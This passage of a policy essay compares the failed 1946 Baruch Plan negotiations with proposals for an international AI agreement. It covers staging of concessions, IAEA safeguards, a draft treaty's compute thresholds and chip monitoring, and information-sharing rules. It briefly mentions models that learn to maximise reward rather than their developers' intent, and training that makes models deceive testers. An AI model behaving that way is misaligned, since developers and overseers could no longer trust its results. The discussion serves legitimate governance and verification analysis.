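Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role and added punishments that no great power could veto. His speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), also made the order of disarmament explicit. Governments would first have to agree on an adequate system of control, get it working effectively and set up the punishments. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

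Early on, the Authority would gather complete information about uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a survey of Soviet resources, with the Americans initially giving nothing in return. The speech, however, called for information on world supplies, including American ones. Even so, disclosure would have put the Soviet Union at a much greater disadvantage. If American planners knew where the Soviet mines were and how much they produced, they could estimate when the first Soviet bomb would be ready and decide what to attack to prevent it. Soviet planners could do much less with the same information about American mines while the United States had a stock of bombs and they had none.

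The United States could have taken part in the survey, decided that controls were still inadequate and left with its bombs, its factories and much better knowledge of the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States needed no formal right to stop the process, because it could leave its main concession until last and dispute whether the conditions for it had been met.

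Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made a similar criticism at the time. He said the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium. In his view, the Americans wanted the Soviets to reveal this information before deciding whether to continue negotiating, while the United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition.

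Baruch had a serious reason for putting disarmament last. He estimated that once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a state that seized one might make a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. American forces were also too small after the war to defend Europe against a Soviet invasion, and officials counted on the bomb to compensate. Such a government would want proof that the controls worked before giving the bomb up. But under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union had to provide most of the proof and bear most of the risk.

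### Gromyko's reversal

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the opposite order. Countries would agree not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing stocks within three months. They would have six months to pass laws punishing violations, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that June. Each government would punish violators within its own borders, according to another report, *Soviet's Proposal*. Two United Nations committees would organise the exchange of information and see that countries kept the agreement, but any permanent member of the Security Council could veto action on atomic matters.

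Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. If the process had stopped after three months, the United States would have had no bombs and no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet project was continuing. It could have built more bombs with the factories and experts it still had, but the Soviet Union would have had the stronger army in Europe in the meantime. The Soviets would have given up very little by the end of the three months and could have blocked stricter inspections later.

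The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered Gromyko with examples of earlier bans that countries had broken, such as one on poisoning wells. Past violations are a good reason to doubt a bare promise, but they don't make the order Baruch proposed fair, because the United States was also asking the Soviets to rely on its promise to disarm eventually.

### The vote of 30 December 1946

The Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but Kihss (1946), who was at the meeting, reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (*New York Herald Tribune*, 31 December) that the commission voted and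 sent its report to the Security Council.

The Soviet abstention signalled that the plan would fail in the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, though it did not block anything in the commission. Kihss called the vote a triumph for the American plan and thought the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. The two sides had moved closer on inspection, as the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

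The two sides still disagreed about the order. Gromyko wanted to start at once on a convention banning atomic weapons, while the report made the ban one part of a larger treaty on control. The report also let the commission decide when each stage was complete. Ten of the commission's twelve members had just voted for the American plan, so the Soviets had little reason to expect a neutral decision.

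The Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the United States Congress, the commission wrote two more reports and admitted a stalemate in the second, in May 1948. The talks stopped in November 1949, shortly after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

### Whether any plan could have succeeded

Oppenheimer blamed the Soviet government for much of the failure, but he also faulted the Americans. In Summerscales's account, he called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He thought the Americans should have approached Soviet leaders directly instead of relying on United Nations forums, and that they had undermined their case by praising openness while guarding their secrets. Summerscales adds that the Soviets had shown cautious interest in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report but rejected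 Baruch's version immediately. Baruch's vanity also influenced the American plan, since he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report other people had written.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Many American officials thought their lead would last for years, partly because Groves believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. The two countries were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would probably have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their survival.

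An agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to control nuclear weapons seems possible only under very different conditions. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position, perhaps if Stalin had died in 1945, or the two countries might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia. If they had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, they could more easily have found a symmetrical bargain. An agreement might also have been possible if leaders had been far more worried about an arms race decades ahead.

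This account is persuasive about the obstacles but less certain about Stalin, since, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Gromyko said that Stalin would certainly not have given up the bomb, but he said so forty years later. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or desirable. Nobody made them a fairer offer, so this evidence doesn't show how they would have answered one. Stalin might well have refused that too, but the Americans would have learned more about his intentions from that refusal, because even a government that wanted international control had good reasons to reject the sequence Baruch proposed.

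Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is only one case, and that one large shock could have produced a different result. That warning is hard to reconcile with their claim that failure was overdetermined, unless the shock was as large as Stalin's death. The outcome is weak evidence on whether such schemes can work. The objections to particular steps are more useful to somebody designing an agreement now, because any two rivals with different things to lose could raise them.

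### A rule for staging

The consultants wanted the United States to be secure if their plan collapsed. A fair plan would do the same for every party, leaving each at least as secure after every step as it would have been without the agreement. Each party should also expect to gain more by completing the plan than by stopping partway.

Suppose state A has eight bombs and state B has four hidden sites where it is trying to make one. Each bomb A scraps makes A worse off by 1 point and B better off by 1. Each site B opens makes B worse off by 2 points and A better off by 2. If they finish, each gains another 5 points because they no longer have to race. The table shows how far each state is above or below its starting position after each round, with A listed first.

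| | Sites first | Bombs first | Two bombs for each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | +4, −4 | −4, +4 | 0, 0 |
| **Round 2** | +8, −8 | −8, +8 | 0, 0 |
| **Round 3** | +4, −4 | −4, +4 | 0, 0 |
| **Round 4** | +5, +5 | +5, +5 | +5, +5 |

All three orders lead to the same final outcome. But if B opens its sites first, A has 8 points after the second round and would get only 5 by finishing, so A does better by stopping. B can work this out in advance and will refuse to begin. This is roughly the Soviet objection to Baruch's plan. The second column shows the American objection to Gromyko's plan, since there B does better by stopping.

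If the states trade two bombs for each site, neither gains by stopping between rounds. Within a round, however, one state may still have to act a few days before the other. If B opens a site and A then keeps its two bombs, A gains 2 points but loses the chance to gain 5. Each round therefore has to be small enough that cheating in it is worth less than completing the process.

Real concessions are harder to divide. A state with two bombs can still destroy two cities, so giving up the last pair is a much bigger sacrifice than giving up the first. B might also open three unimportant sites and hide the fourth. Depositing a sealed list of all four at the start, to be opened one entry at a time, would prevent B from dropping a site later. But B could still leave one off the original list, and A would probably want to keep its last bombs until inspectors had spent some years looking.

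The parties also have to agree on what would happen without a deal. Americans who expected their monopoly to last twenty years would want more in return for ending it than those who expected it to last four. Somebody also has to decide when a round is complete. If A decides, it can claim that B's disclosures are inadequate and wait, which restores its hidden veto. A panel that neither side controls would be safer, provided a delay by one side automatically suspended the other's next concession.

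It also helps to begin with concessions that a state can take back. The consultants of 1946 distinguished knowledge from physical plants. A government that loses confidence in an agreement can restart a factory, but it can't make a rival forget what it has learned. The sequence Baruch proposed would have had the Soviet Union reveal early where its uranium was, and the Soviets could not have moved the ore if the process had then failed.

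Staging is harder for AI than for atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but no similar plateau is visible for AI, so a state that gained a small advantage halfway through might be able to keep increasing it. Two governments could start by letting inspectors seal a tenth of their advanced chips rather than by sharing training methods, because either could break the seals if the other cheated but could not take back a method it had explained.

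## Setting the limit and checking that it is kept

Any agreement that limits a technology needs to limit something inspectors can count. For example, a deal to trade two bombs for each hidden site works only if both states can count the bombs and the sites. What inspectors count should also be closely tied to the danger, so that a state that keeps to the limit is less of a threat, and the limit should be hard to evade.

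The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the size of battleships and the total tonnage of battleships each navy could have. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but set no limit on their number. Navies responded by building cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons, and Britain, the United States and Japan had to negotiate another treaty in 1930 to limit those too.

### How nuclear safeguards work

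Nuclear *safeguards* are the most developed checks on any dual-use technology. They consist of accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that show whether a state is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing.

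| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into parts for a bomb. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment, which could take up to a year. But a prepared state could shape plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so it might finish well within the one-month goal.

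A state first declares what material it has and where. Plant operators record every movement of the material, and inspectors compare the records with what they weigh and sample. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

Accounting alone isn't precise enough for the largest plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, an 80 kg shortfall could be a measurement error, or someone could have removed enough plutonium for ten bombs. Cameras and seals help because they can show whether anybody moved the material.

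Iraq exposed a bigger gap. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors who checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, found nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Its main method used huge electromagnets, which the United States had tried in the 1940s and abandoned as inefficient. Iraq had also begun preparing to take the inspected fuel for a bomb. Its declarations had accurately described the material they covered but left out most of the programme.

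The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it also declare their uranium mines, their manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, related research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which may reveal enrichment long after it has stopped. These powers make a hidden programme much harder to run, but only in states that have accepted the protocol.

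### Counting the computing behind an AI model

*Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is AI's closest equivalent to a kilogram of plutonium. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty based on this measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that other states could join. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose operations, which are easier to define and measure.

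Article I bans the development of superintelligence, and Article III sets up a council and a technical body to run the agreement. Articles II and IV set the limits. Developers could not train any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, they would have to submit their code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. They would need no permission for runs below 10²².

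The ban would set its limit below the amount of computation companies were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, since copies of many are public, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

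### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't see operations, so under Article V they would count chips instead. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, into declared facilities. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but they would have to register each chip's type, location and serial number, and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

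The draft gives estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach its thresholds and when governments could register them all.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
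| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Large clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Satellites can detect the buildings, their waste heat and their power lines, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. For clusters of 100 or fewer, governments would depend on sales records, informers and undercover purchases. The draft is inconsistent about these small clusters. Article V allows 120 days to find and move every cluster above the limit, but the timetable doesn't schedule registration of the smallest ones until the second year.

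Some chips are already missing from the official records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At the speeds in the table, 100,000 of them working together could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

New chips would be easier to track. Under Article VI, monitors would follow them from the factory to the data centre, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines it needs for them. But China is building its own supply chain, so new chips may become harder to track.

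Future chips could also report where they are. A chip can exchange signed messages with a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server by fibre-optic cable. That could reveal that a chip had left the country, though not which building it was in. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends requiring such a system on new chips and making them stop working if anyone disables it. Chips already in use are harder to locate this way because they would need a software update, which an owner with something to hide could refuse.

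### Checking what the chips are doing

Someone with a cluster of 100,000 chips could break the draft's ban in an afternoon, so monthly visits would be useless. Article VII therefore requires continuous monitoring. Some of this monitoring would resemble nuclear safeguards, for which the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

Other checks would work from outside the chips, by measuring a data centre's electricity use, heat and network traffic. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Operators could therefore connect the chips with slow cables that allow a model to answer questions but make large training runs impractical. This difference in data exchange may shrink as training relies more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, because much of that process consists of running the model.

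Mechanisms built into the chips could record or restrict their work, or let the coalition's council switch the chips off remotely. Operators would also declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. If 1% of declared jobs were false and inspectors reran 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But rerunning declared jobs can't reveal a job that ran on undeclared chips.

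Much of this technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip checks able to withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions would be possible within months. Manufacturers would then have to build new chips or modify old ones. In the meantime, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were switched off. Barnett says the early work has to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations to systems that can resist attacks by governments.

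When inspectors suspect an undeclared site, Article X allows a challenge inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Inspectors may find no trace of a model in the data centre that trained it, whereas enriching uranium can leave particles on a plant's walls. The largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

The approval rule is a more serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the council, which at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. To make up for this, the draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence services and on informers, to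 whom member states would offer asylum.

### Limiting research as well

Even if chips were counted, people could find ways to train a dangerous model with fewer of them. Article VIII therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body would decide which work to monitor and which to ban. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other narrow uses would remain legal.

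Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred may be essential. It would be difficult to hire many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But a new idea may need only a few people and ordinary computers, and AI systems that can do the research would make tracking people much less useful.

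These rules bring back the policing that the consultants of 1946 wanted to avoid when they rejected inspection of national atomic programmes. Their alternative, an agency that owned all the uranium, would not work for ideas about how to train a model, because nobody can own them all.

The remaining articles cover disputes, enforcement, testing, amendment and withdrawal. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the same thresholds. The figures are best guesses, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and negotiators would have to revise them.

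### How a threshold loses its force

A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁵ in two. After four years it would take less than 10²⁴, and the draft treaty would no longer ban it.

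Barnett reports estimates of the annual gain ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows how long a ban at 10²⁴ would keep out today's models at different rates of gain.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Model that takes 10²⁶ today | Model that takes 10²⁷ today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The research restrictions are meant to slow this process. Without them, even the unregistered clusters could eventually match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. If training became six times more efficient each year, that would be enough in about three years, assuming the new methods worked on such a small cluster.

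Developers may already need less computation than regulators assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that applied only above 10²⁶, the figure in California's SB 53, would miss those models. Another Anthropic founder, Sam McCandlish, said the company had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

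The disclosure is less damaging to the MIRI draft, because its ban starts at a threshold a hundred times lower, but it still means less time before the ban stops working. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that it covered most of the year's models but not all, so the largest could have used more computing power.

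The decline may also be speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, an independent research group, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If AI helps researchers find better training methods, the past rate of improvement will be a poor guide to how long a threshold can last.

The draft allows the head of the technical body to lower a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the whole council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore leave a threshold too high by not approving the change. A limit that fell every year unless both agreed to keep it would be safer, though a state that expected to need more computing would be less willing to sign.

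### Limiting something other than training compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves partly by their models' *pretraining loss*. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. A company would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a limit on the number of operations, a limit on loss would account for more efficient pretraining.

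OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that their loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The models would have reached a limit based on the older trend much sooner than expected.

Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes later and can greatly improve a model. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

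| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A model trained that way with badly designed rewards can learn to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers wanted.

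Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside companies. Capability is a more direct measure of danger than computing is. But a test after training comes too late to prevent a model from existing, and the developer may not know how to bring out everything the model can do. Two rivals would also have to agree on a test that neither could rig. Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, a technical body would test models trained with permission and use the results to decide whether the computing limits needed to change, which is a sensible use of such tests.

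A limit on the total number of working chips would be simpler to check. It would cover pretraining, reinforcement learning and AI systems that do research, so developers could not evade it by moving work from one to another. The world had AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the operating supply at the end of 2025, so a general cut would fall mostly on other users. The effect would also be temporary. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, researchers would make up for losing half their chips in less than five months.

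States could instead limit what companies use their chips for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the computing time used by every job and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and companies use more of their chips to serve customers. They say the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but they think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That seems accurate enough to confirm that an industry has slowed down, but not to rule out one secret training run, because 6% of a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than three weeks.

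Chips still look like the best thing for inspectors to count, with the limit based on capability tests. This approach depends on inspectors being able to find the chips and on dangerous models continuing to need a lot of them.

### How governments could lose the means of restraint

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make restraint harder or impossible. He classifies five as almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He classifies six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips, and four as clearly reversible, such as states' refusal to accept verification.

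Training spread across many sites would weaken a limit based on cluster size. A thousand unregistered clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $500 million, which many governments could afford. Even if the distance between them reduced their efficiency to a tenth, together they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week. The draft would count them as one cluster if they worked together, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent state might disguise it.

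A dangerous model would be even harder to control once someone had trained it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the trained model. The developer could delete it, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy remains, because training leaves copies on many machines. Inspectors would then have to monitor even small clusters that could run the model.

Scher and colleagues concentrated their 2025 draft agreement on training because they thought that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker now that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies. An agreement would also have to monitor the use of today's models if they can do enough research to produce dangerous successors.

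Barnett concludes that governments should track chips, keep their production concentrated and develop monitoring technology now, even if they don't want to restrict AI yet, because there may be no clear warning before it is too late. This advice is easier to accept than the full treaty because it would cost less and let governments decide later whether to restrict AI. But it would also make countries that cannot buy chip-making machines more dependent on those that can, and the dependent countries might reasonably want something in return.

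### Whether anyone could verify an AI agreement

Many people doubt that great powers would accept this much inspection. Vaynman and Volpe expected governments to refuse because AI would run throughout their armed forces and economies. Military data centres are the hardest case. The draft would allow more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners at these sites. This might make the treaty acceptable, but it could also create a loophole like Euratom's exemption for defence.

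Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. START I led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and each side shared nearly all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. Under the earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a factory, and X-ray some of them, without entering the factory. Similar arrangements could protect some secrets at data centres. Satellite images, electricity use and purchase records would add evidence without anyone entering a military site.

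The START treaties are good evidence that rivals will open sensitive sites when they want an agreement enough. They are weaker evidence on whether inspectors could detect enough cheating in AI. Each side still had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance, but one hidden training run might. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of the world's AI chips, the rest would have the computing power of about 20,000 H100s. Gathered in one place, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

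How much this matters depends on *breakout time*, the time a violator needs to get from a breach to a usable decisive capability. If states destroyed their AI chips and closed the factories that make them, a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to notice. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because it would also end the safe use of existing AI, and because they were optimistic that monitoring would work. States that trust the monitoring less would have to give up more of their chips.

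## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

When governments publish more about their own programmes, inspectors have less to search for and rivals have less reason to assume the worst. But a published training method or bomb design can reach people who would use it to do harm. The parties to an agreement have to decide which facts each must reveal and which it may keep secret.

### Bohr's open world

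Niels Bohr, who took his concerns about the bomb to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, wanted governments to reveal nearly everything. In a memorandum to Roosevelt that July, he warned of a postwar arms race. He called for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's summary. He wanted the Americans to approach the Soviets before the American bomb was finished, when an offer to talk would seem less threatening.

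In September, Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the project secret and make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so the secrecy did not stop Stalin from getting the bomb, though it meant he was not offered cooperation.

Later that month Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, sent a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They forecast that other countries could catch up within four years, and they did not think the United States could monopolise the raw materials. They proposed sharing the science with every country, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections. The Soviet Union tested a bomb just under five years later.

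According to Summerscales, Stimson came to a similar view, arguing that nobody could hide facts of nature and that trying to would encourage the Soviets to build a bomb in secret.

Bohr made his case again in June 1950, a few months after President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), he told all the member countries that, whatever international authorities they might set up, "full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security." In a 1964 passage quoted by the newsletter writer johnw, Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr thought people needed privacy to make mistakes and correct them, but that anything that might threaten the world's security had to be open to the world.

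But openness is riskier for some states than for others. If the American government had opened its laboratories, it would have lost some military secrets. Stalin's government would also have exposed its prison camps, poverty and military weaknesses, and might not have survived the scrutiny. A survey of uranium deposits under the Baruch Plan would have had the same unequal effect.

Bohr's idea of openness worked better once a Soviet leader wanted it to work. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser on nuclear arms control, with several steps between 1986 and 1989 that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to outsiders. Von Hippel thinks these steps helped end the nuclear arms race. But Gorbachev already wanted to end it, so this is better evidence that openness can speed up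 an agreement than that it can make leaders want one.

### What secrecy did to American policy

Bohr complained that wartime secrecy had prevented open discussion and so made statesmen's work harder (quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation). Zaidi and Dafoe find a lot of evidence for this in the American debate of 1945 and 1946, much of it involving General Groves.

Groves usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this forecast partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. He claimed that the effort controlled 97% of output by December 1945. Few people knew about it, so few could question the forecast. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviets could find good ore and build a bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case properly. Groves could also win an argument by pointing out how little his opponent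 knew. President Truman accepted the long forecast, which made an early agreement seem less urgent.

Secrecy also hurt military planners. In January 1946 one planning committee listed 17 Soviet cities as targets and estimated that attacking them would require 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The bases the planes would have flown from had no pits for loading the bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that Groves was withholding intelligence from them.

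In February 1946 the press revealed that Soviet spies had tried to obtain atomic secrets. Support for international control and for civilian control of atomic energy at home fell sharply among officials and the public. Some scientists also grew more cautious after hearing rumours that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have been the anonymous source for some of the spy stories.

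Soviet spying was real and gave people good reason to trust the Soviet Union less. But much of the science behind the bomb was public, and the hardest part was building the factories. People might have been less frightened if they had known this, instead of imagining that there was a single "atomic secret" to lose.

Secrecy can also help negotiations by letting leaders make offers that a hostile public might punish. Zaidi and Dafoe mention Nixon's opening to China and the Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians as examples. The damage in 1946 came mostly from officials hiding facts from colleagues who needed them. A government can keep its negotiating position private and still let several departments check the estimates behind it.

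### Sorting the information

Bush and Conant separated science from manufacturing. A modern agreement needs finer categories, because information differs in how much it reassures a rival and how much it helps an attacker.

| Information | What an agreement should do with it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and location of facilities | Require each party to tell the others | Inspectors need a list to check, and satellites will find most large sites anyway |
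| Results on danger and safety | Publish, leaving out any recipe for harm | A rival's accident can hurt everyone |
| Incidents | Report to the other parties within hours or days, and publish later | Others may have the same fault, or mistake an accident for an attack |
| Methods | Decide case by case | Nobody can take a method back |
| Designs and model weights | Keep secret, but let inspectors test them | A thief may be able to use them at once |

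Even bitter rivals can exchange lists of facilities. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have swapped lists of them every January, including in years when they were fighting. The governments give the lists only to each other, so terrorists gain nothing from them. But neither side inspects the other's sites, so either could leave a site off its list.

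Safety information is worth sharing even with an enemy. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, publicly described the locks that stopped soldiers from firing American nuclear weapons without permission, partly in the hope that the Soviets would copy them. He could explain the purpose of the locks without explaining how to open one. Similarly, an AI company could publish that a training method makes models deceive their testers, so that its rivals would know to check for the problem.

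Governments tend to hide incidents out of embarrassment. The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, and workers at a Swedish power station discovered it two days later from radioactivity on their shoes. By September, states had agreed on a convention that requires prompt warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Reports of AI incidents could go through a channel between Washington and Beijing. They should not lead to automatic penalties, or operators will stop making them.

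### Proving a fact without revealing the rest

Some secrets matter to both sides of a treaty. Suppose a country promises to dismantle a hundred warheads. Inspectors want to be sure that the warheads are real, but they could learn how to build one from a detailed measurement.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a method for avoiding this problem. Inspectors choose a reference warhead from a missile in service, because a country would be unlikely to keep a fake there. They then compare it with the warhead the country wants to dismantle. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and leaves marks in detectors behind it.

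Before the test, the host country secretly adds marks to the detectors. If a real warhead lets 600 neutrons through at one point, the host puts 400 marks in that detector, so the total after the test is about 1,000. It adds enough marks at every other point to reach the same total, so the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's shape or contents.

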